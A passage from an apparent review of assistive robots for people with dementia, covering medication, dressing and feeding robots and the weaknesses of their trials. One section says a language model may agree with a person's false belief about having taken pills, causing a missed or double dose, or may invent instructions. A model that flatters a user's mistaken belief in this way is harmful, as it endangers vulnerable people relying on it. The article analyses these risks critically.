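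The experiment also tested reminders to keep going, given every 30 or 60 seconds. People spent 453 seconds on each colouring step with a reminder every 30 seconds, compared with 371 seconds without reminders. Cannings and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of persistence, but the colouring was no more accurate or complete. The reminders could also have slowed people down by interrupting them about 15 times per step.

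### A robot with a hidden operator

Unlike a tablet, a robot on wheels can go to the person. The Toronto researchers who developed COACH tested one called ED, which was 102 cm tall and had a screen for a head. The screen showed a smiley face or a video of the next step. ED guided ten people with Alzheimer's disease (MMSE scores from 9 to 25) as they washed their hands and made tea in a mock apartment inside a hospital.

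*Speech recognition in Alzheimer's disease with personal assistive robots* (Rudzicz, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes the instructions for the hidden person who operated the robot. The operator watched the robot's video and let the participant start each step if they wished. If the participant asked for directions, the operator played the matching recording. If the participant wanted to do a step their own way, the operator agreed unless this would skip something essential. If the participant was looking for the sugar, the operator turned the whole robot towards it. There was time to chat about the weather while the kettle boiled.

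Almost all of these rules require judgement. The operator could tell a harmless variation from a skipped step only by understanding what the person was trying to do. The operator also watched for signs of distress and typed answers to questions that no recording covered. Success at making tea with ED's help is therefore evidence of what a skilled human can do with a loudspeaker and some video clips.

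Rudzicz and colleagues later tested whether software could do one part of the operator's job, recognising speech, by running it on the recordings. During tea-making, it got between 5.8% and 19.2% of the words right, depending on the vocabulary and on noise filtering. In a sit-down interview, it reached 41%. It recognised the carers' speech no better in the interviews, so dementia was not the main cause of the errors. The microphones were in the room, not on the robot, and people often had their backs to them. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2014, but people still turn away from room microphones while making tea.

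*Collaboration of an assistive robot and older adults with dementia* (Begum, Huq and colleagues, 2015) lists behaviour in the videos that would be hard for an autonomous robot to handle, including natural conversation, emotion and lapses of memory. *Robots to assist daily activities* (Wang, Sudhama and colleagues, 2017) reports the interviews about acceptance that Koutentakis and colleagues later summarised. One possible drawback raised in the interviews is that a robot could reduce people's contact with their carers.

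These papers appear to describe the same ten people. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* (Bradley, Shanker and colleagues, 2023) counts the observations and the interviews as two of its 16 studies, so anyone tallying the evidence could easily count these people twice. Later accounts can also leave out the operator. For example, a caption in UHN Research's *Robots That Give a Helping Hand* (2015), on the hospital network's own news page, calls ED "voice activated".

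### A robot that looks for the pill bottle

*Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a medication robot the team built that needs no operator. It is a Pepper, the talking humanoid, with an extra computer on its back and a depth camera on its head. Image-recognition software, which the team adapted with 1,200 photographs, looks for the pill bottle and a bottle of water. When the user presses a button and speaks, the Whisper program turns the speech into text, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o chooses the reply.

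Pepper is designed to offer three levels of help, as a good carer would. At the lowest level, it gives a spoken reminder, for someone who has only forgotten. At the next, it also turns its head and points to the pill bottle. At the highest, it leads the person to the bottle and talks them through opening it, taking the prescribed number of pills and drinking some water. After each instruction, it waits for the person to confirm, and repeats or rephrases the instruction if they don't answer. Gangaraju and colleagues do not specify when Pepper should move up or down a level.

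To find the bottle, Pepper drives to places that someone has marked on its map beforehand. At each one it stops, sweeps its head 30 degrees to either side and checks the camera images. If it detects a bottle, it combines the position in the image with the measured distance to get a point in space. Let d be the line from the robot's arm to that point, with d_x its forward part, d_y its sideways part and d_z its height. The arm then needs two angles:

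sideways angle = atan2(d_y, d_x)

upward angle = atan2(d_z, √(d_x² + d_y²))

The atan2 function turns a pair of distances into an angle. The calculation is reliable if the software detects the object correctly. But the software, as described, recognises a pill bottle and not which medicine is in it, and many people with dementia have several medicines.

Twelve healthy adults from a university, nine of them in their twenties, tested the robot Pepper. Each first searched a cluttered laboratory for an emptied pill bottle while Pepper stood by to give spoken hints on request. After a 15-minute break, they searched again with Pepper leading the way. They found the bottle in an average of 29.7 seconds when Pepper led, compared with 91.8 seconds when it didn't, and rated the search with Pepper leading as slightly less work.

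Everyone seems to have done the two searches in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain. Pepper also had a list of places to look that the participants lacked. The comparison mostly shows that following a guide that has this information is quicker than searching without it.

The study did not test whether Pepper could judge when someone needed more or less help, because the experimenters had fixed the level of help for each search and the participant started the guidance by pressing a button. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, which might one day reveal that a person is staring at the bottle without knowing what to do, but the robot did not use that data.

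The buttons for starting and stopping a recording confused even healthy adults, who also complained of slow replies and delays in detecting objects. The team had not timed each part of the system, so they could not tell which part was slow. They plan to replace the buttons. They describe the study as a preliminary check before trials with older people, and do not assume that the results apply to people with dementia.

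The task ended when the participant opened the cap and told Pepper so. In a real home, this reliance on the person's word would be the system's most dangerous feature. A person might say yes without swallowing the pills and miss a dose, or forget having taken them an hour earlier, follow the robot's instructions and take a second dose. COACH's false alarms, by contrast, usually caused only irritation or the use of some extra soap. A medication robot needs an independent record of which pills have left the box, and a test with an empty bottle cannot show how the robot would perform without one.

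### The New Hampshire home robot

The robot in Brian Marquis's home belongs to a University of New Hampshire project called MARSS (Mobile Assistive Robot with Smart Sensing). Momotaz Begum, who worked on ED, leads the technical side. This time, no hidden operator controls the robot. *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging* (Arthanat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

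Cameras and sensors around the home feed a program that tracks the current situation. For example, the man might be in the living room and the robot on its dock, no alarm has gone off, and it is time for his morning exercise. A second program checks whether this situation calls for any of the services the team has set up for that household. If it does, a third draws up a detailed plan for the robot, called a behaviour tree, with branching actions and checks. The robot then goes to the person and plays a prerecorded audio or video message. Another module monitors whether all the others are working.

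The services differ from home to home. In one home described in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025), a robot suggests that a man take a walk with his wife whenever the temperature rises above 65°F (18°C). In another, the system raises an alert if a man recovering from a hip fracture tries to get out of bed at night. A third participant had asked for a daily reminder to put on the right shoes before going out. The reminder worked as requested, but he found it intrusive because he knew he could manage this himself, and it made him feel less capable.

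Five married couples tried MARSS at home for between one and six months. In four couples, one partner had mild to severe dementia. The fifth couple, neither of whom had dementia, had volunteered to test an early prototype. When a person with severe dementia could hardly interact with the robot, it addressed their husband or wife instead. The team excluded people who were uncooperative or had a history of aggression that put them or the equipment at risk. That is reasonable for a first trial, but COACH's team excluded much the same people, and their carers badly need help.

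The researchers interviewed the couples every month and scored progress with Goal Attainment Scaling. Each household agrees on its own goals, and each goal gets a score from −2 (much worse than expected) through 0 (as expected) to +2 (much better than expected). The overall score gives more weight to goals that are important or were hard to reach without the robot. This method suits a robot that does something different in every home, but a +1 in one home and a +1 in another may reflect unrelated changes, and the score depends heavily on what people expected at the start.

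The published evidence consists of interview themes and goal scores from five couples, all of whom had the robot. The 2026 paper presents the work as a demonstration of how to design a robot together with its users, and it is valuable as that, but it cannot establish that MARSS gets people to take more of their medicine or makes life easier for their carers. *Feasibility of a Novel Socially Assistive Robot With Smart Sensing* (Arthanat, 2025), a conference abstract, had announced the pilot while the analysis was still under way. *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs, 2026), an undergraduate thesis that Arthanat supervised, reports that carers felt less burdened, but describes this result as preliminary.

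The university's publicity makes stronger claims. In September 2026, UNH (2026) announced that the home tests had brought "positive feedback", and that participants had praised the robot's reliability and its effect on carers' stress. The announcement gives no figures. It also says that the robot "ensures" that people comply with its prompts. No recorded message can do that, and the man with the shoes would not have welcomed being made to comply. Ten months earlier, Begum had told Sanborn that MARSS was a research prototype that graduate students kept running. The team plans a randomised trial with a standard set of services. The trial should count how many reminders the robot fails to give and how many it gives for things already done.

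### Speech that the robot cannot understand

MARSS plays recordings partly because, as Begum told Sanborn, "Generalist AI is not ready yet" for robots that serve people in the community. Other teams want a robot that can hold a conversation, but it first has to understand what people say.

Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025), in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, measured how often this fails. They programmed Misty, a small tabletop robot, to deliver a talking therapy in which people name famous places, complete proverbs and reminisce. Misty is intended for home use, but they first tested it in single sessions at housing for older people, with three dementia professionals and five people with mild to moderate dementia. The robot used Google's speech recognition.

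| Person | Right answers, out of 11 | Answers the robot marked right | Responses the robot failed to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 7 | 6 | 15% |
| Professional 2 | 11 | 9 | 4% |
| Professional 3 | 6 | 4 | 37% |
| Person with dementia 1 | 3 | 2 | 52% |
| Person with dementia 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Person with dementia 3 | 4 | 3 | 44% |
| Person with dementia 4 | 5 | 4 | Not recorded |
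| Person with dementia 5 | 6 | 4 | 59% |

*From Akinrintoyo and Salomons, with percentages of right answers converted to counts.*

The people with dementia spoke quietly, mumbled and paused to think. The software treated a pause as the end of the answer, so the robot often carried on while the second man was still trying to speak. The robot accepted 13 of the 18 right answers that the people with dementia gave. Another problem was the wording of an expected answer, which was "Palace of Westminster" when people called the building Parliament.

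The robot understood nothing the second man said, yet Akinrintoyo and Salomons report that he felt relaxed and engaged throughout. His session would have scored well on a questionnaire about enjoyment. The robot's lack of understanding hardly matters in a therapy session, and he may have benefited. But if a person with the same voice told a bathroom robot that the water was too hot, his politeness would hide a serious failure.

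In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) tested a later version of the robot in nine people's homes for a week each. It used a speech recogniser adapted to the hesitations of people with dementia. The researchers asked for one session a day. Participants completed 31 sessions in 63 days, which the researchers describe as nearly half. But one man did three sessions on his first day, and people used the robot on only 26 of the 63 days.

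Getting started was again a large part of the problem. People most often missed sessions because no carer was available to help. A 98-year-old man who lived alone and depended on a carer's help completed none. One woman could not make the swiping movement that unlocked the tablet. Power cuts, bad internet connections and an unplugged robot caused another eight missed sessions.

The robot used only prewritten sentences, and some people noticed. One man said he had expected it to react to what he told it. A language model would allow the robot to do this.

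### What language models add, and how they go wrong

Older reminder robots can answer only the questions a programmer foresaw. A language model can answer others, rephrase an instruction that the person did not follow, and fit the wording to their habits and interests. In *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026) review robots that use such models and find that most are existing talking robots with better conversation. The models have improved the robots' perception and physical abilities much less.

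Conversation with a robot in a day-care unit for older patients improved after Blavette and colleagues added a language model, according to a summary by Qiu and colleagues. The robot understood people more often, and usability scores rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100. Other refinements between the two rounds of testing may have contributed.

Many of the people who might use such a robot want simple things from it. One participant in *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* (Lima, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) wanted a robot that would remember their tasks and remind them at the right time. Qiu and colleagues report that Lima and colleagues also compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a physical robot. People talked readily to all three, but found the robot harder to use because they had to remember a name to call it by.

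Reminder robots that use language models can make errors that a recording cannot. For example, if speech recognition software transcribes "I haven't taken them" as "I have taken them", the model receives a clear but false sentence and replies fluently. An older system with a short list of accepted answers is more likely to fail visibly, by asking the person to repeat themselves.

Models also make things up. Qiu and colleagues cover another study, in which Irfan and colleagues recorded incoherent replies, outdated information and frequent interruptions when older adults in Sweden talked to a robot running GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer models are far more coherent. But even a model that rarely makes up facts lacks information about the person's kitchen, so it may mention a switch that their kettle does not have. It may also give a correct instruction at the wrong moment, such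 as telling someone to pour the water before it has boiled, because it has only a description of what the person has done so far. Most healthy adults would ignore such an instruction, but a person who needs prompts to make tea may follow it.

Developers can limit this by using an ordinary program to choose the next step and the model only to word it. Qiu and colleagues found other precautions in use, such as forbidding medical advice, restricting the robot to approved sources, and giving a safe stock reply when the software cannot reliably interpret what the person said. Browne and colleagues tested a humanoid robot that held reflective conversations with older adults and reported that 47% of logged inputs ended in a stock reply. The robot avoided saying anything harmful, but it gave no real answer to those inputs.

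Agreement with a false belief is harder to prevent, because language models tend to go along with the person they are talking to. If a woman wrongly tells her medication robot that she has already taken her tablets, a model that accepts this causes her to miss a dose. If she wrongly insists that she has not taken them, the model may persuade her to take a second dose.

Training the model to contradict people would not be a good answer either. Akinrintoyo and Salomons built their therapy robot on the principle "connect, not correct", which seems right for reminiscence. It helps nobody if a robot argues with an old man about the year he visited Rome. A robot that both chats and gives reminders has to distinguish the beliefs it can let pass from those it needs to check against other evidence, such as a sensor in the pill box. When that evidence contradicts the person, the safest response is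 probably to call a carer, if one is available. Gangaraju and colleagues designed their robot's dialogue to cope with distraction and reluctance, but their volunteers had no false beliefs about the pills, so the study did not test how the robot would handle them.

Qiu and colleagues found few studies that report how often a robot failed, how often it nearly caused harm or when a human should step in. Some teams still used hidden operators for functions related to the autonomy they claimed. Some projects aimed at dementia left people with dementia out of the evaluation or substituted invented patients. Browne and colleagues reported a poor result, 47%, but most of the other teams have not published a comparable figure.

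## Dressing: a system tested on healthy volunteers

More carers help with dressing than with any other basic task. *An Assistive Technology System that Provides Personalized Dressing Support* (Burleson, Lozano and colleagues, 2018) cites figures from 2011 in which 61% of carers helped with dressing, 52% with feeding and 34% with toileting. To get dressed, a person has to pick clean clothes, put them on in order, the right way round and right side out, put each limb through the correct hole and do up the fastenings. An early mistake, such as leaving out the underwear, may go unnoticed until the other clothes are on and have to come off again.

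The person is partly naked for much of this time, and the helper may be their son or daughter. Mahoney, Coon and Lozano (2016), in *Latino/Hispanic Alzheimer’s caregivers experiencing dementia-related dressing issues*, held focus groups with 20 family and paid carers in the American Southwest. One carer described a man who buttoned his shirt wrongly and told his family to leave him alone. Another regularly chased a woman around the house with her clothes after a bath, until the woman curled up on a little chair. A third had put her husband in elasticated clothes because he could no longer manage zips, and he accused her of dressing him as a woman. The clothes that are easiest for a carer or a machine to put on may be ones the person finds humiliating.

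### A chest of drawers that gives instructions

DRESS is a chest of five drawers that talks a person through dressing while the carer is out of the room. The carer puts one item of clothing in each drawer, in the order the person will need them. They bring the person, in their underwear, to the chest, attach a skin sensor to a wrist or leg, start the program from a phone and leave. A recorded voice, which can be the carer's own, asks the person to open the top drawer. A small screen on that drawer shows a green light, and the other drawers show red. When the person takes the clothing out, a reader in the drawer detects its radio tag, and the software starts searching its camera images for barcode-like markers printed on the front, back and inside of the garment.

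If a man puts his shirt on backwards, the marker on its back faces the camera. The software detects this marker and plays a message that names the mistake and explains how to correct it. He takes the shirt off and turns it round. The software then records each arm as dressed once a marker from that side of the shirt's front has been visible for two seconds. If only one side is visible for more than five seconds, it classes the shirt as half on and prompts him again. Finally, it measures the gaps between two pairs of markers beside the Velcro that fastens the front. If both gaps are small enough, it records the shirt as finished and plays a message asking him to close the drawer, and the light on the trouser drawer turns green.

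The back of a shirt may also face the camera briefly while someone puts it on correctly. To avoid a false alarm, the software is meant to wait until a marker has stayed in view for a minimum time. Earlier tests had suggested three seconds, but the published rules require two seconds for most markers and set no minimum for the one on the back.

The skin sensor measures electrical conductance, which tends to rise with stress. If conductance keeps rising, DRESS plays a song or video the carer has chosen to soothe the person. If that fails, or the person remains stuck, DRESS alerts the carer.

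Most of the carers in the focus groups liked the idea, particularly the privacy and a voice that never gets angry. They disagreed about whose voice it should be. Some wanted the carer's, while others, who had fought with their relative over dressing, preferred a stranger's. One woman worried that a talking screen might confuse her mother, who already talked about people on the television news as if she could see them there. Another said that computers fail, so the carer would have to stay alert anyway. But Mahoney and colleagues had shown them only a five-minute video, in which an actor played the person with dementia.

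### Eleven volunteers and nine scripts

Burleson and colleagues tested DRESS in a laboratory on 11 healthy people aged 19 to 41, who put the marked clothes on over a T-shirt and shorts. An experimenter showed each volunteer a picture of how to wear the garment and arranged it in the drawer to suit. The shirt had five conditions: correct, backwards, inside out, one arm in, and Velcro misaligned. The trousers had the same conditions except the last. After putting the garment on, the volunteer stood in front of the chest of drawers and slowly said "done, one, two, three", then followed the prompts to correct any deliberate mistake and stood still again. Everyone did all nine conditions twice, which gave 194 usable trials. The team did not test the skin sensor.

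| What DRESS had to detect | Times it failed |
|---|---|
| A limb in a sleeve or trouser leg | 4 of 388 |
| Shirt on backwards | 6 of about 22 |
| Trousers on backwards | 3 of about 22 |
| Velcro misaligned | 7 of about 22 |
| Shirt finished, with no acted mistake | 10 of 22 |
| Trousers finished, with no acted mistake | 5 of 22 |

*From Burleson and colleagues, whose detailed results give 4 failures, not 5, for the finished trousers.*

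The first figure is impressive, but it covers the easiest part of the job. The last two rows count trials in which volunteers were supposed to dress correctly and DRESS did not register that they had finished. The abstract describes these cases as "incorrectly identified", which might suggest that DRESS mistook one dressing error for another. DRESS also failed to register that volunteers had finished in some trials where they acted out a mistake and then corrected it. Over all conditions, it missed a finished shirt in 46 of 108 trials and finished trousers in 19 of 86.

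Some volunteers stood too far from the camera or at an angle to it. Others covered the markers with a hand while adjusting their hair or collar, and oversized clothes folded over the markers. Some people left the Velcro crooked even after a prompt, a failure that was not the software's fault.

### A correct shirt that the machine rejects

A man with dementia may not be able to tell when a message that something is wrong with his shirt is mistaken. He may take off a shirt he had put on properly, and if the message is in his daughter's voice, he may think she is criticising him. In the COACH trial, false alarms did the most harm to the resident who followed prompts most readily.

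The failure would also hold up the rest of his dressing, since the trouser drawer does not turn green until DRESS has registered the shirt. If the failures in the table are independent for the two garments, he would get through without a hold-up only 42% of the time (12/22 × 17/22), even if he put both on correctly. The rest of the time, he would stand in front of the chest, perhaps in his underwear, while a voice asked him to fix a problem that did not exist.

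DRESS seems less likely to make the opposite mistake of telling the carer that a badly dressed person is ready. It never recorded half-on trousers as finished, and a backwards shirt hides the front markers that the system needs to detect.

### What acted mistakes leave out

None of these figures is an error rate for people with dementia. An overall error rate depends both on how often a system fails with each kind of behaviour and on how common that behaviour is:

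E = Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of dressing attempts in which behaviour i occurs, and eᵢ is the system's error rate for that behaviour. The laboratory test estimated eᵢ for nine behaviours. The experimenters set pᵢ by asking for each behaviour equally often. Real values of pᵢ would have to come from watching people with dementia get dressed.

The test also left out many real behaviours. Burleson and colleagues describe an earlier dressing monitor by Matic and colleagues, who listed among the common failures putting clothes on in the wrong order, putting them on the wrong part of the body and choosing clothes unsuited to the temperature. The volunteers acted out none of these. They made one mistake at a time and knew what it was, so they could understand the correction. A confused person might respond to the prompt by making a different mistake or walking away with one arm in the shirt.

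None of the volunteers was frightened or refused to dress. The woman who curled up on her chair would never have reached the first marker, and the test could not show whether a song would calm her or whether the carer would get the alert in time.

The behaviours missing from the test would probably make the results worse. But DRESS also missed some markers because the volunteers dressed too fast, which would be less of a problem with most 80-year-olds. The laboratory error figures therefore can't be relied on even as a minimum.

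Burleson and colleagues defend their choice of volunteers by arguing that healthy adults differ from people with dementia mainly in cognition. This reasonably supports using volunteers to test a camera, although a 25-year-old's shoulders also move differently from an old person's. It gives little reason to expect the prompts to work for people with dementia, because understanding a prompt is a cognitive task. A better defence is that a prototype should first be tested on people whom its failures cannot upset. Acted mistakes also let the researchers know exactly what the software should detect, and carers had recommended this approach. The test was a proper first step because it exposed a serious fault before anyone with dementia encountered it.

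The team planned to run home trials next, at first without people whose physical limitations might make dressing difficult. Eight years later, there appears to be no published trial of DRESS with people with dementia, although some people with the condition have given their opinions of dressing aids in interviews for *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*.

### Robots that pull a sleeve on

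DRESS cannot help someone who is unable to move their arms well enough to dress or who no longer follows instructions. Several teams are building robots that put the clothes on for the person. Typically, a robot arm holds the garment by the shoulder and pulls the sleeve over the person's hand, past the elbow and up to the shoulder. A depth camera shows where the person's arm is, but the sleeve soon covers it, and the cloth can catch if the hidden elbow bends slightly. Many of these robots also measure force, because a snagged sleeve resists the pull.

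*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) classes a force above 15 newtons as a possible snag and one above 35 newtons, about the weight of a 3.5 kg bag, as hazardous. In one trial, the robot paused within five milliseconds of the force crossing the upper limit. After pausing, the robot asks the wearer, through a chatbot, to free the cloth, or backs off and tries a slightly different path. Together, these two methods cleared 45 of 54 serious snags. With the safeguards off, the force reached 40 to 60 newtons before the wearer pressed an emergency stop.

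The wearers were two healthy members of the research group. The force limits came from trials in which an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy people who were imitating the stiff postures of stroke patients. To report pain, the wearer typed a message to the chatbot, and the robot slowed down, or stopped the attempt if it was already at its lowest speed. Many people with dementia could not type such a message, especially with one arm in a sleeve. For them, the robot would have to detect pain from a flinch, a cry or a change of expression, but it did not use any of these as inputs.

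Other teams have focused on arms that move. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a robot's program in simulation on arms that stayed still. They then refined it with camera and force data from 192 real attempts on eight people in their twenties. In the final test, 12 people aged 21 to 39 copied six arm movements from videos and improvised a seventh. The robot covered 85% of the arm on average. A trial stopped if the force exceeded 18 newtons or the wearer asked to stop.

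*Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guides the robot by vision alone, without force readings. The software tracks the patch of bare arm just ahead of the sleeve, works out how far it has moved since the last prediction, and shifts the robot's path by a similar amount. With nine participants, the robot covered 88% of the arm on average. It covered the whole arm when people waved or moved their arm up and down, but only half when they reached out to take an object, slightly less than the same program covered without the tracking. The safety limit on force at the tool is 120 newtons.

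The three limits of 18, 35 and 120 newtons are not strictly comparable, because the force at a gripper is not the same as the pressure on the skin. Still, the highest is nearly seven times the lowest, and none of them came from tests on frail old people.

Both moving-arm experiments tested one sleeve, which the robot was already holding at the start. Coats are harder because the first sleeve restricts the movement of the second, as Liu, Han and Wang (2026) explain in *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation*. Their two-armed robot puts the sleeves on in turn. Socks grip the skin, so Tsukakoshi, Miyake and colleagues (2025) added touch sensing to a robot that put socks on ten people (*Close-Fitting Dressing Assistance Based on State Estimation of Feet and Garments*).

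Nearly half of user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the disability in question, according to *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024). Recruitment is slow, and travel to a laboratory is difficult for disabled people. The researchers instead took one robot to a user's home for several week-long stays and another to a trade fair, where 24 people with motor impairments or related disabilities tried it in four days. Dementia researchers could copy the home visits, though a noisy trade fair would suit few of their participants.

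### When the person pulls away

The force on the robot rises when a person resists, just as it does when the cloth snags. Rafiq and colleagues' robot can respond to a snag by backing off and trying again for up to about 40 seconds. A woman who held her arm against her chest because she did not want the jacket on could therefore face repeated attempts for that long. A carer would know from her face and voice that she was refusing.

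Hao and colleagues present their robot's ability to cope with "non-cooperative" movements, such as scratching an itch, as a strength. That ability is useful when someone has an itch, but pulling an arm away may be the only way a person with severe dementia can refuse. A robot that gets better at finishing the sleeve despite such movements also gets better at dressing people against their will. The volunteers could end a trial by asking. Developers need an equivalent for people who cannot ask, such as a rule that the robot stops and calls a carer the second time someone pulls away.

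Sudden movements are also a physical danger. The robot that Hao and colleagues tested takes about a second for each step, so it may be slow to change course when someone jerks an arm back, although the robot's own arm gives way somewhat under pressure. Sun and colleagues' robot reacts much faster, but it covered less of participants' arms when they swung them 80 to 100 cm nearly once a second. Participants also had to keep their arm still until it was in the sleeve, because otherwise it could miss the opening.

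*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) identified 105 hazards from the robot's actions and 41 from users' actions, which included sudden movements, confusion and changes of mind. Safety standards written mainly for factories often recommend an emergency stop, but stopping can also cause harm. A robot that freezes halfway through dressing someone leaves them attached to it by the sleeve, and they could fall if they try to stand up. A dressing robot needs to be able to let go of the cloth safely, and a carer has to be close enough to take over.

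## Eating: mealtime robots and feeding arms

### What goes wrong at the table

As with washing, a person with dementia may not start a meal without a cue, or may stop partway through. Even people with mild dementia can forget that they are in the middle of a meal, as Barrué, Suárez and colleagues (2024) point out in *NYAM*. A television can distract them, and someone with agnosia may not recognise what is on the plate as food. In the later stages, many people have trouble chewing and swallowing.

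Carers also report anger, thrown food and refusal to eat. Astorga, Cruz-Sandoval and Favela (2023), in *A Social Robot to Assist in Addressing Disruptive Eating Behaviors*, interviewed six professionals, four from a dementia day centre and two from a nursing home. Staff at the day centre tolerated spills and gave people plenty of time to feed themselves. When the centre reopened after the COVID lockdown, staff noticed that people's behaviour at meals had got worse. Relatives at home often lack the time or patience to let the person eat unaided, so they feed the person directly, which looks like another case of excess disability.

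A talking robot can help with some of these problems by announcing that lunch is ready, regaining the attention of someone who is distracted, and naming the food for a person who still follows speech. It cannot help with a weak swallow. There is little evidence on mealtime prompting, even when humans do it. The scoping review *Interventions to address mealtime support needs in dementia* found only four studies of how staff help during the meal itself, 12% of those it covered.

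### Brian 2.1

Goldie Nejat's laboratory at the University of Toronto built Brian 2.1, a robot with a human-like upper body and a silicone face that can smile or look sad. Robinson (2023), in *An Intelligent Social Robot for Assisting with Multiple Daily Activities*, describes how the robot monitored a meal. Force sensors in the tray detected when food was taken from the dishes, and infrared cameras from Nintendo Wii controllers tracked the utensil. A Kinect depth camera recorded which way the person's face and body were turned.

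Brian then followed a fixed set of rules to choose what to say. If the person had not taken any food, Brian prompted them to pick some up. If the food was on the spoon, it suggested a bite. It gave encouraging prompts, such as a remark about how good the main dish smelled, in a happy voice. Other prompts told the person where something was, and Brian gave these in a neutral voice while pointing to the item. If the person seemed distracted for long, it gave these location prompts with a sad face and voice. It also greeted people and told jokes.

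Over two days at a care home, Nejat's team watched 40 older people either eat with the robot Brian or play a card-matching game with it. Some had mild Alzheimer's disease, some had milder cognitive impairment and some had neither, and the team did not separate the three groups' results. Thirty-three stayed engaged throughout, and 35 always did what the robot asked. The one man who never complied said its voice interfered with his hearing aid. The 22 people who filled in a questionnaire rated their enjoyment of the robot's talk 4.65 out of 5, but its usefulness 3.44.

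Sessions averaged under 13 minutes. The team measured engagement and compliance, not whether the robot led anyone to eat more. A second test, of mealtimes, involved eight care home residents, all over 80. *Digital Commensality*, a review of technology at the table, calls that test's results positive but preliminary, and raises the possibility that the jokes could become stale.

Astorga and colleagues designed a home mealtime robot for people with moderate dementia who can still feed themselves. It is a version of EVA, a talking robot with a screen for a face. It uses a camera to detect when someone stops eating or leaves the table, and responds with encouragement or music. The team asked carers to assess the design and separately measured how accurately the software recognised these behaviours. Neither test can show whether someone with dementia would eat more with EVA at the table.

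Other researchers have deliberately excluded dementia. *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots* describes a Danish pilot for people whom rehabilitation staff considered "poor eaters". The pilot excluded anyone who scored 23 or less on the MMSE or could not feed themselves. The MMSE cutoff rules out many people whose dementia NICE would class as mild.

### A robot for several activities

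Nejat's laboratory has since moved from working on single tasks to building a robot that can recognise many. Robinson's thesis describes two systems for Leia, a small humanoid based on the commercial robot Nao. The first coaches people through dressing. Stretch sensors in the clothes measure how the joints bend, software infers which step the person has just finished, and Leia learns by trial which style of prompt works best. Robinson demonstrated the dressing system at a technology conference and surveyed people there by questionnaire, so the ratings are first impressions, not evidence about dementia care. The second system recognises activities, including eating, but the thesis does not develop a mealtime coach.

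*PovNet+* (Robinson, Pashangpour and colleagues, 2026) extends the recognition system so that Leia can offer help without being asked. The software combines video, the positions of 19 joints and the locations of 38 kinds of household object. A hand moving to the mouth could mean several things, but if a fork is in view, the person is probably eating.

The earlier version forced every movement into some known activity, so walking between rooms could trigger irrelevant help. The new one first checks how much the person is moving. For each joint j, it adds up the distance travelled between one video sample and the next:

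mⱼ = Σₜ ‖Jⱼ(t+1) − Jⱼ(t)‖

Here Jⱼ(t) is the joint's position at time t. The software averages mⱼ over the 19 joints and continues only if the average lies between a minimum and a maximum taken from its training examples. It then compares the movement and nearby objects with the average pattern for each known activity. A close match is a familiar activity, while a poorer match may be a new activity or a familiar one done in an unusual way.

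The minimum filters out fidgeting but creates a problem at meals. A man who sits motionless because he has forgotten to start his soup hardly moves any joint, so the software would probably class him as doing nothing relevant and never offer help. A man who has finished might sit just as still, and telling the two apart requires information about the soup, some of which Brian's tray provided, though crudely.

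The software also updates its patterns for each user as it observes them. This should suit someone who has always eaten left-handed, but the software could also come to treat a slow decline in someone's eating as normal.

Robinson and colleagues tested Leia with several users in a cluttered living space and report that it recognised familiar, new and unusual activities and responded appropriately. They designed it for people with many kinds of impairment, from neurological to muscular. A test of Leia for dementia care would need to include people who do not start eating, stop halfway through a meal or try to drink from a serving dish.

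### Arms that lift the food

Feeding arms are for people who cannot bring food to their mouths. A camera usually locates the food, and the user chooses a piece on a screen. The arm spears it with a fork, finds the user's face with a camera and stops just short of the lips. The user then leans forward to take the bite, though some arms put the food inside the mouth for people who cannot lean.

The arm must also detect when the person is ready. Pressing a button is the simplest signal. People who cannot press one can open their mouths instead, but people also open their mouths to talk. One user with limited movement therefore chose to signal by holding their mouth open for a long time, so that talking during dinner would not trigger the arm. This requires inventing a signal and remembering it, which a person with dementia may not be able to do.

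A feeding arm needs to react to touch as well as to commands to stop safely. One system that puts food inside the mouth classifies each contact as it happens, then either keeps moving towards its target or gives way to the force. Thirteen people with various medical conditions who needed help with eating have tried it.

The best recent evidence from ordinary settings concerns ADA, an arm that can handle almost any food a fork can pick up. The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) reports that six people with motor impairments each used it to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One of them, Jonathan Ko, who helped design the research, then used it at home for ten meals over five days. Its developers rely on users to notice and correct many of its mistakes. This is sensible for Ko, but a person with dementia who cannot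 follow what the arm is doing would lack that main safeguard.

The fork is also a limitation, because people with swallowing problems often eat puréed food, which needs a spoon. In 2026 people with motor disabilities advised another team on spoon-feeding robots. Their concerns included how much food the spoon carries and whether it arrives without spilling. These are design preferences and do not show how well such robots work for people who have trouble swallowing.

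People with dementia are largely missing from this work. Barrué and colleagues, whose own robot uses adjustable strategies to keep a diner's attention, found that most earlier feeding systems had not been tested with real patients. ADA was tested with people recruited for their motor impairments, so success in those tests cannot show that a feeding arm is safe for someone who forgets to chew.

### Choking, burns and the wrong plate

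Food that blocks the airway can kill within minutes. Smaller amounts of food or drink can enter the airway and lungs, which is called aspiration and may cause pneumonia. Aspiration does not always make a person cough, so a robot could feed someone badly for a week without its log recording an error.

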